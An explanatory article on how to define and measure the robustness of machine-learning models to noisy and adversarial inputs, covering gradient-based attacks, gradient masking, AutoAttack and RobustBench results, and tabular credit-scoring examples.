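# Robustness of AI model outputs to adversarial and extreme inputs, and how to measure it

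## What makes an output robust

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs change. An attacker may alter an image so that a classifier misclassifies it. Ordinary noise, such as bad lighting or a typing error, may have the same effect, and a recession may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such a change to an input is called a perturbation, and it is adversarial if someone chose it to make the output wrong.

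A model that does well in tests can still fail badly in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) collects several examples. A pneumonia detector relied on incidental cues such as hooks at the edges of its X-ray images. A system for grading diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images from a field study in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. A coloured patch in the scene was enough to disable the visual flow system of self-driving cars.

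A small made-up model shows what anyone measuring robustness has to settle first. A lender scores loan applicants with the formula

s = 2a − b + 2c

and approves the loan when s is above 0. Read a as income, b as existing debt and c as savings, each on a scale where 0 is the average applicant. One applicant has a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, which gives s = 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the lender approves. Is that approval robust? The question has no answer yet, because it leaves four things open.

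### Four choices and a formula

The output could be the score, the yes-or-no decision, the explanation given with the decision, or the scorer's accuracy over thousands of applicants. One can change without another. For example, the score s can drop from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing the decision. The stability measure in one software library in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* covers both the prediction and the predicted probabilities.

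The evaluator also chooses a reference output to compare with the perturbed output. This reference can be the model's own output on the unperturbed input or the correct answer. Leaving this choice unstated causes a good deal of confusion in the field.

The evaluator also has to specify the kind and size of the perturbations. The largest size that a test allows is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Finally, the evaluator has to set the tolerance, which is how far the output may deviate before it counts as a failure. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model supporting clinical decisions, which needs a much tighter tolerance than one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

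With the four choices in place, the claim "this output is robust" becomes a formula:

d(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ τ for every δ in Δ

Here f(x) is the model's output on the input x, δ is a perturbation, Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, d is a distance between outputs, and τ is the tolerance. For a yes-or-no decision, d is 0 if the two decisions agree and 1 if they differ, and τ is 0. If the reference output is the correct answer, it replaces f(x).

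The words "for every" make this a worst-case claim. An evaluator can weaken it by drawing perturbations from some distribution and requiring only that the average distance stay below τ, or that the failure probability (the chance that a perturbation pushes the distance above τ) be small.

The readings can give different answers for the same model and the same applicant. Suppose the income figure a can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, and the lender tolerates a change of 0.8 in the score. The worst error moves the score by 1.0, so the score is not robust in the worst case. The average error has size 0.25 and moves the score by 0.5, so the score is robust on average. Errors larger than 0.4 move the score by more than the lender tolerates, and they occur 20% of the time, which may or may not be acceptable. If the lender cares only about the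 decision, the only errors that matter are falls of 0.45 or more, which turn approval into refusal and occur 5% of the time.

Freiesleben and Grote favor the worst-case reading. They give every state in the allowed set equal standing, so a single outlier breaks robustness however unlikely it is. They treat weighing states by likelihood as a separate activity, uncertainty quantification, which can give an optimistic figure even where the unlikely outcome would be devastating. They add that nobody can assign probabilities to many of the changes that matter in deployment. This is a fair point, but the worst-case reading has a drawback too, because its verdict can depend entirely on where the evaluator sets the boundary of Δ. In the example, shrinking the largest income error from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the verdict from "not robust" to "robust".

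Whether to measure robustness by the worst case or by a probability should probably depend on what causes the perturbation. The worst case matters when an attacker is searching for the worst input, but a probability better describes the effect of random noise, which isn't the result of a search. A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) on statistical methods for assessing neural networks allows several measures: the drop in performance, the share of test cases that fail, and the probability of a violation. It requires a threshold for each, fixed before the assessment.

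Robustness measures also commonly combine the worst case over perturbations with a probability over inputs. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) covers models that predict a number and a band around it. Each data point has a region of possible alterations, and the aim is for the whole region to lie inside the band. The risk is the probability that a data point's region does not lie entirely inside the band.

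### What the published definitions settle

ISO/IEC (2021), an overview of assessment methods for neural networks, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and a note extends the circumstances to hardware failure. This definition can't be tested as written. Taken literally, it would also exclude every system, because there are always some conditions under which a model's performance drops, as Freiesleben and Grote point out with reference to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. The assessment procedure in the same ISO/IEC document is narrower than the definition. It begins with a statement of robustness goals, in which the evaluator chooses the targets and metrics.

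A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, uses "functional correctness" where the 2021 text uses "performance". According to the software-quality site arc42, this is because software engineers take "performance" to mean speed and efficiency. The wording also makes clear that robustness means maintaining correct output, which is not the same as unchanged output.

Freiesleben and Grote's own definition makes explicit the choices that "any circumstances" leaves out. A *target* is robust to a *modifier* if changes to the modifier, within a stated *domain*, move the target by no more than a stated *tolerance*. The formula above is a special case, with the output as target and the input as modifier. The definition also covers other pairs, such as the robustness of a model's explanations to retraining. Hornischer (2026) still cites it as the unified account of the concept. However, it leaves these choices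 to whoever applies it, and almost any model counts as robust if the domain is narrow enough or the tolerance wide enough.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the textbook idea that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output. This definition doesn't specify what counts as a small change or which output matters. Requiring performance under "some kind of small perturbation" to stay close to normal performance still leaves open which perturbations to consider, how to measure performance, and how close is close enough. Every answer depends on where the system will run. The paper concludes that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, which can be robust in one setting and not in another.

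Two questions can take the place of a general definition of robustness: robustness of what, and robustness to what? The first is about which aspect of performance has to hold. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, precision matters most, because showing one harmful clip is worse than hiding some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alerts in return for higher recall, the share of real cases that the system finds. The second question is about which perturbations the system has to withstand, and the answer depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft distinguishes difficulties inside the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a bad microphone is a difficulty inside the domain, while Austrian German lies outside it, and a good result on one is no evidence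 about the other.

Tamponi and colleagues support their case with two published studies of convolutional networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier on tissue slides altered by six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both groups reported AUROC, which measures how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, before and after the attacks or the change of population. Their results are not comparable, because one study measured resistance to manipulation and the other measured transfer to a new population.

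That much is convincing. The comparison does less to show that the two systems *needed* different tests. Tamponi and colleagues take manipulation to be a plausible risk in digital pathology and a shift in population to be the expected problem for the X-ray model, but someone could tamper with a chest X-ray too, and tissue slides also vary between hospitals. What the pair of studies shows is that researchers chose differently and that the word "robust" hid the difference. (EU law divides the field by cause instead, with accidental causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain.)

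### Stability is not correctness

Output stability means how little an output changes under a perturbation, whether or not it was right to begin with. Stability is easy to measure because we can run the model with and without the perturbation and compare the outputs, without knowing the correct answer. Two cases show why stability is not enough to make an output robust.

A scorer that approves every loan applicant is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its output, but it is useless. Freiesleben and Grote describe robustness as "trivially given" when the modifier has no effect on the target, and they make decent performance on ordinary data a precondition for any analysis of robustness. Measuring performance alone does not solve the problem. If 80% of applicants deserve a loan, the scorer is right 80% of the time before the perturbation and, as long as the right answers stay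 the same, 80% of the time after it, so its performance does not drop. Only a comparison with what a trivial model would achieve reveals that the scorer is useless.

The other case is a change that should alter the output. Suppose a recession lowers the applicant's income feature a by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. The score becomes −1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = −1.1 and the lender refuses. This is a failure by any stability measure, but the applicant may be unable to repay, in which case refusal is right. If the same fall of 1 comes from a clerk's typing error and the applicant's income has not changed, refusal is wrong. The right decision depends on whether the income itself changed or only the record of it, but the model receives the same numbers either way, so its output cannot distinguish the two cases.

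*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the research literature by this distinction. All of them compare the model's output on the perturbed input with a reference output, but they use different references. The table applies them to the recession case, assuming that approval was right before the fall in income and refusal is right after it.

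| Definition | The perturbed output fails if it differs from | Refusing after the real fall in income | A scorer that approves everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's original output | fails | never fails |
| Corrupted instance | the correct answer for the original input | fails | fails for applicants who never deserved a loan |
| Error region | the correct answer for the perturbed input | passes | fails for applicants who do not deserve a loan now |

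The corrupted-instance definition fits the typing error, where the task is to recover the right answer from a damaged record, and the error-region definition fits the recession.

All the definitions agree when the model was right on the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the correct answer. Invisible pixel changes to photographs meet the second condition, so image researchers did not need to be careful about which definition they used. Outside such cases, the definitions can disagree. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only when every feature on a certain list is "yes", and found that the definitions sometimes gave significantly different figures for risk and robustness. If a model has learned such a rule perfectly, switching one listed feature to "no" changes a "yes" output to a correct "no". Under the prediction-change definition, this counts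 as a vulnerability, even though the model never makes a mistake.

Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition as the default. They are right in principle, but few evaluators can follow this recommendation because it requires knowing the correct answer for every perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects the error-region definition for this reason and adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Robust accuracy, the most common measure in the field, also uses the corrupted-instance definition. It is the share of test inputs for which the model still outputs the original label under the worst allowed perturbation. This compromise is reasonable as long as the perturbations don't change the correct answer, which evaluators have to check.

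A robustness test can easily fail to check whether the altered input should still get the same label, as in an example from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor. Its robustness guide describes a classifier that flags false police reports. To test it, the provider replaces 5% of the words in each report at random, using a general list of Spanish words, and studies how the output varies. Most such edits will be harmless, but a report in which "stole" has become "returned" may deserve a different label.

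When the correct output should change with the input, the formula still applies with a suitable tolerance. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods distinguishes stability, how far an output stays the same, from sensitivity, how far it varies. It recommends the stability test for decisions such as classification, on domains where the expected answer is known to stay similar. A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to react to informative changes, which looks like a mistake. AESIA's example for sensitivity is an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose dose must change with the patient's readings and stay within the manufacturer's limits. Tests can also check the direction of a change. In the 2025 draft, adding a positive phrase to a text should raise a sentiment classifier's confidence that the text is positive, or at least not lower it by more than a set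 amount.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness through task metrics such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a framework drawn from a theory of model validation. The objection has some merit, because accuracy on perturbed inputs depends on both how accurate the model was originally and how much the perturbation reduced that accuracy. Reporting the original accuracy and the drop side by side largely addresses this problem.

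### Local and global robustness

Everything said so far about the applicant with s = 0.9 is local, meaning that it concerns one input and its surroundings. The 2023 ISO/IEC text gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". A local property might require that the label stay the same when that photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees. Proving this for one photograph doesn't guarantee it for another. A global property has to hold for all possible inputs. It is much harder to specify when the features are pixels, which have no meaning individually, than in an aircraft collision avoidance system, where each feature has a physical meaning and a valid range.

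The credit scorer's *decision* cannot be globally robust. An applicant with s = 0.02 loses the loan if a falls by 0.01, and any scorer that approves some people and refuses others on a continuous scale has such borderline cases. Global claims about the *score* are easier to make. If only a changes, and by at most 0.1, any applicant's score moves by at most 0.2. A higher income also never lowers anyone's score. Global claims about classifiers usually have to be limited in some such way, either to the underlying score or to inputs at a safe distance from the decision boundary.

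AESIA says providers of high-risk systems must verify both kinds, in line with the state of the art and the risks involved. It suggests spreading local tests as widely as possible over the expected domain, partly to find areas where the model is much weaker than in nearby ones. Robust accuracy summarizes local tests by averaging the results of a check on each input in the test set. It applies to new inputs only as far as they resemble those in the set.

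### The robustness curve

A robust accuracy of 60% means little without the perturbation budget ε at which it was measured. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing measures at a single point with a plot of robust accuracy across many budgets. For a classifier, the height of the curve at ε is the share of test inputs for which the smallest perturbation that causes an error is larger than ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy, where ε = 0, and never rises as ε increases.

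Two scorers' curves of accuracy against budget can cross, so which scorer is more robust can depend on the budget, the largest change allowed in the input. Suppose three loan applicants all deserve approval, the lender approves any score above 0, and only the input a can change. The first scorer gives the applicants 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, with a weight of 2 on a, so the lender refuses them once a has fallen by 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively. This scorer gets two of the three right at a budget of 0.1 and only one at 0.3. A second scorer with the same weight on a gives all three applicants 0.4, so the lender refuses them all once a has fallen by 0.2. It gets all three right at a budget of 0.1 and none at 0.3.

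A robustness ranking at one perturbation budget is weak evidence about the ranking at any other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked image classifiers built to resist attacks at budgets other than the reference budget of RobustBench, the usual public ranking. Nearly every model changed place. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, 17 models moved by at least five positions when perturbations were measured by Euclidean distance. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two positions when perturbations were measured by the largest change to any single pixel value. Yet *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget.

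Scionis and colleagues build a single ranking from the gap between each model's curve and the best result that any model in the pool achieves at each perturbation budget. This removes the need to pick an arbitrary ε, but the ranking depends on which models are in the pool, and it counts perturbation sizes that a particular user may never encounter. Someone who knows which sizes matter in their application does better to read the curve at those sizes.

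A robustness curve also depends on how distance is measured. A model that holds up against faint changes spread over a whole image may do much worse against large changes to a few pixels. A loan scorer that approves everybody has a perfectly flat curve, even though it ignores its input. At large perturbations, the reference output becomes unreliable, because a large enough change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, just as a real fall in an applicant's income may turn a good loan into a bad one. Past that point a falling curve no longer counts against the model, so the evaluator has to use knowledge of the data to decide where the curve should end.

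## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

Every point on a robustness curve depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, which the evaluator has to find. There are too many perturbations to try them all. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and even if each number could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3^3072 possible pictures. Evaluators therefore search for an input that breaks the model, as an attacker would. Researchers call the search an attack and the input it finds an adversarial example.

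### Threat models and distances

The result of an attack means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either trivially easy or impossible to refute. It is trivially easy if anyone can "fool" an animal classifier by swapping a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog, and impossible if the developer can dismiss any successful attack as something the model never had to withstand.

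The attacker may want any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that papers proposing defences usually report untargeted results, because a model that resists all untargeted attacks also resists all targeted ones. For a lender, the direction of the error also matters, because applicants want refusals turned into approvals and hardly ever the reverse.

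A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows how its defences work, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Most research assumes a white-box attacker because full access allows the strongest attacks, which give the most accurate measurement of robustness according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

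The attacker is usually limited to inputs within a set distance of the original. Image researchers mostly use the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single number in the input. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps, which is hard to see. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes.

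### Searching for the worst perturbation

A model's decision is a poor guide for a search, because it stays right until the moment it is wrong. Attacks therefore work on a loss L, a number that rises smoothly as the model gives less probability to the correct answer y. The attack looks for

the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) showed that the attacks then in use were all ways of solving this problem, some better than others.

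The simplest attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient of the loss to determine whether raising or lowering each input value increases the loss. It then moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss.

This is easy to do by hand for the credit scorer s = 2a − b + 2c. The applicant has a score of 0.9. If each input can move by up to 0.2, the worst change lowers a and c and raises b by the full 0.2. The score falls by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is 0.2 times 5, the sum of the weights' absolute values. The new score is −0.1, so the lender refuses the applicant. The smallest budget that flips the decision is 0.9 / 5 = 0.18, because the score then reaches exactly 0 and the lender no longer approves.

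The 0.18 is measured in ℓ∞ distance. In Euclidean distance, the smallest perturbation that flips the decision has size 0.9 / 3 = 0.3, because the weight vector (2, −1, 2) has length 3. In ℓ1 distance it has size 0.45, with the whole change made to one of the two inputs with weight 2. All three numbers describe the same applicant and model, so a perturbation budget is meaningful only if its distance is stated.

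For a linear model such as this one, a single step finds the true worst case. A neural network bends, and a direction that raises the loss at the starting point may lower it further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each input a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
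3. If the new point lies outside the budget, pull it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat, often 20 to 100 times, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

An attack on the scorer with α = 0.1 and a budget of 0.2 can start at the applicant's own figures, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), to keep the arithmetic simple. The first step changes them to (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), which lowers the score to 0.4. The second changes them to (0.3, 0.7, 0), which lowers it to −0.1. A third step would exceed the budget in every input, so the attack moves the inputs back to (0.3, 0.7, 0), and further steps give the same result.

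PGD is not guaranteed to find the allowed input with the highest loss when attacking a neural network. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This has held up quite well for networks like theirs, but it proved unreliable for other people's defences.

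Other attacks set no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The Carlini–Wagner attack maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the perturbation, and adjusts the penalty's weight to make the perturbation as small as it can. DeepFool approximates the decision boundary as flat, moves the input to where that approximation places the boundary, and repeats until the decision changes. These attacks need more computation per input, but one run gives an estimate of the whole robustness curve.

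An attacker without the gradient can often estimate it. Suppose an applicant can query the lender's scorer and sees that raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02. The weight on a must be 2, and the applicant can find the other weights with two more queries. Estimating one gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 picture would take over 3,000 queries, so practical attacks on images try random changes and keep those that help. Some need only the final decision, not the score. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result transfers to the original. Attacks without the gradient are usually weaker. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

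### Why many small changes add up

If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε moves its score by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Random noise moves the score less because its effects mostly cancel. If each input independently goes up or down by ε with equal probability, and all the weights have size m, the score typically moves by about εm√n.

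The worst case is therefore larger than typical noise by a factor of √n. For the credit scorer the two are close, since coin-toss errors of 0.2 typically change the score by 0.6 and at worst by 1.0. For a CIFAR-10 picture the factor is 55, and for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels it is 388. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same point using the smallest flipping budget. For a linear classifier, this budget is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.9 / 5 for the credit scorer. With many inputs, that sum can easily be much larger than the score, which makes the budget small.

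Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training with random noise protects a network against an attack. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on FGSM examples, called adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Good performance under random noise is therefore very weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

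### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy counts an input only if the model withstands *every* perturbation within the budget, and an attack can't check them all. When an attack fails on an input, the evaluator counts that input as robust, though a better attack might have broken it. The measured figure can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy on those inputs, but never lower, as long as the perturbations leave the correct answer unchanged. (A proof that no perturbation within a certain radius can succeed gives a bound from the other side.)

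Running two attacks on the same model shows how the weaker one overestimates the model's robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, using the same 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For eleven of the classifiers, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The ranking also changed, with one network leading another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailing it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The error is larger with FGSM, a one-step attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one defended CIFAR-10 network scores 60.4% under FGSM and 48.1% under AutoAttack.

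These errors are modest for networks without masked gradients. For about five years, much of the field published robustness figures with far larger errors.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Suppose the lender's software multiplies the score by 1,000 before converting it to a probability of approval. No decision changes, because multiplying by 1,000 doesn't change a score's sign. But our applicant's probability of approval is now 1 / (1 + e^−900), which a computer rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss is exactly 0. An attack that starts from the applicant's figures has no direction to move in, so the evaluator records the approval as robust at any budget, although it still flips at 0.18.

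This is called gradient masking. The model is as vulnerable as before, but its gradients no longer guide the attack to inputs that fool the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its raw scores by a constant, which can't change any decision, restored the gradients and made PGD effective.

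Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attack, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of the seven passed the image through a step that has no usable gradient, others added randomness, and others ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

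An attacker can get around each of these tricks. If a step has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient as if that step were smooth or absent. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, and reduced four of them to 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy.

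Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none
- a larger budget does not lead to more successes
- an unlimited budget does not lead to success on every input

The lender's doctored scorer shows the third sign. With a budget of 0.2, roughly one random perturbation in 1,500 turns the applicant's approval into a refusal, so 100,000 random tries would almost certainly expose the fault. Random sampling is far less likely to find such a fault in an image with thousands of inputs. This is one reason to doubt that the absence of all five signs means much. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers treated them as a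 sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with one, and Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the results could be trusted. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, in most cases to the level of an undefended or baseline model. They needed no new technique, and their successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Developers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without considering what would break their own. Others had maximised a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have failed.

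One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This deliberately destroyed the gradient by making predictions change abruptly in response to tiny changes in the input. For models like this, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that use only the model's outputs, even when the evaluator has full access to the weights.

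Defenders have a strong incentive to stop searching once the attack fails, and there is no clear point when they have searched enough, so it would be unfair to call the developers careless.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein tried to design a test that doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill or incentives. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their replacement starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. A second version uses a loss that doesn't change when someone rescales the model's scores, so multiplying them by 1,000 would no longer help the lender. AutoAttack combines these two with FAB, which searches for small perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. It has no settings for the user to tune, and it counts an input as robust only if all four attacks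 fail.

AutoAttack was run on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower.

Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is compatible with using AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein present as the minimum test for a new defence. It can expose a weak defence, but passing it does not prove that a defence is strong. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, the public ranking built on AutoAttack, reflects this limit by listing two figures for each model: the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Where the second figure is lower, it is the one to use.

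Language-model agents may take automation further. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code of published image defences and asked them to write working attacks. The best agent broke 21% of the 51 real implementations. Another broke 75% of a set of tidy textbook versions but only 13% of the real ones. These results date from early 2025, so an evaluator could probably automate more now.

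Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the RobustBench results as they stood in July 2026. The most robust model in each category scored as follows.

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
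| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% in 2017 to 75%. The best model still gets a quarter of the pictures wrong, either unaltered or after changes that people barely notice. The rows are hard to compare because attacks on ImageNet may change a picture only half as much as attacks on CIFAR.

All four models come from one 2024 paper, and Bunzel notes that RobustBench contains nothing newer. The table therefore gives the best ranked results for 2025 and 2026, though it may miss progress that nobody submitted to RobustBench. AutoAttack is still the standard test in 2026 papers.

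Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Bunzel's main complaint is that papers rarely report by how much. Compared with ordinary networks, their average loss ranges from 3.5 points (CIFAR-10, ℓ2) to 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). The comparison is rough, since about half of the robust models are matched with a network of similar rather than identical architecture. Still, a developer who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the loss is too large.

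### Attacks on tables of data

A pixel can take any value between 0 and 255 regardless of its neighbours' values, but the entries of a loan application depend on each other. The monthly instalment, for example, has to fit the loan's size, interest rate and term. An applicant can also misstate only some of the entries. An attack that ignores these constraints may produce applications that no lender would accept as valid.

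*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested neural networks with an attack that respects such constraints. The attack combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which can handle constraints that have no useful gradient. On a credit dataset with 28 features and nine constraints, one network's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 7.9%, another's from 68.3% to zero, and a third's only from 66.4% to 53.6%. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore barely predicted accuracy under attack. High dimension makes attacks easier, but a model can be fragile even with 28 features, far fewer than the thousands in an image.

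Adversarial training raised the first network to 70.3% under attack and 73.9% without an attack. It also severely degraded two of the five architectures on this dataset, one of which scored 0% even on unperturbed applications.

An attack that ignores the constraints makes the model look safer than it is if the lender's system rejects impossible applications, because those attempts fail, and makes it look worse if the evaluator lets them through. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the second case. On nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, the models started with an AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates good loans from bad) of about 0.90. PGD with a budget of 0.1 cut it to 0.74 when every feature could change, but only to 0.86 to 0.87 when the attack could change only features the applicant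 can influence, such as income, card debt and the stated purpose of the loan.

Even this milder attack matters to a lender. It cut the number of loans that the simplest model, a logistic regression, flagged as likely defaults from about 17,200 to 15,900.

Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained the models on attacked data and report a sharp gain in robustness, with an AUROC of up to 0.98 on FGSM and PGD examples. That figure is suspicious because the models reach only 0.90 to 0.91 on unattacked loans, and an attack meant to hide bad loans shouldn't make them easier to spot. The attack probably left traces in the data that differed between good and bad loans, and the retrained models learned to recognise those traces. If so, the models would be much less robust against a fraudster using another method. The study's cross-tests also suggest this, because the gain carried over between FGSM and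 PGD, which are closely related, but only weakly to crude random corruption of the entries.

### Attacks unseen in training

The same problem affects images. Athalye and colleagues observed that adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection under other distances, and developers can't know in advance which distance a real attacker will use. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) proposes measuring robustness against attacks that the developer did not train for. It uses six attacks: an ℓ1 attack, elastic warping of the image, changes to its JPEG compression, and adversarially chosen fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise.

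Raw accuracies under such different attacks are not comparable, since a given amount of fog may simply be harder to cope with than a given amount of warping. The score therefore divides by a yardstick for each attack, roughly the accuracy that a network reaches when it trains against that very attack. Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at several budgets) / (sum of the yardstick accuracies at the same budgets)

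If a model scores 70%, 40% and 10% against fog at three budgets, and networks trained on fog score 80%, 70% and 50%, the model's UAR for fog is 100 × (70 + 40 + 10) / (80 + 70 + 50) = 60. The mUAR is the average UAR over the six attacks.

The score is no longer meaningful once developers train on the six attacks. The paper advises them not to, but that is a weak safeguard for a public benchmark. Averaging also hides the weakness of a model that does well against five attacks but fails badly against the sixth, which a competent attacker would choose. UAR is more useful when reported for each attack separately, to check whether robustness to one kind of perturbation extends to others. When it does, the reasons are poorly understood. *Position* (2024) found little theory to predict which unseen attacks a defence will withstand, and most existing work covers only changes too small to see. One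 method that improves robustness to unseen attacks also lowers accuracy on ordinary images as it gets stronger.

### Do small perturbations resemble real attacks?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) disputes that research on small perturbations contributes to security. Many papers call invisible perturbations a serious danger without describing an attacker who would need them. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, blur it or take a different picture, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 steps of an original that the filter's owner has never seen. The paper adds that the best defences against these perturbations optimise the chosen metric directly and don't seem to help under other threat models.

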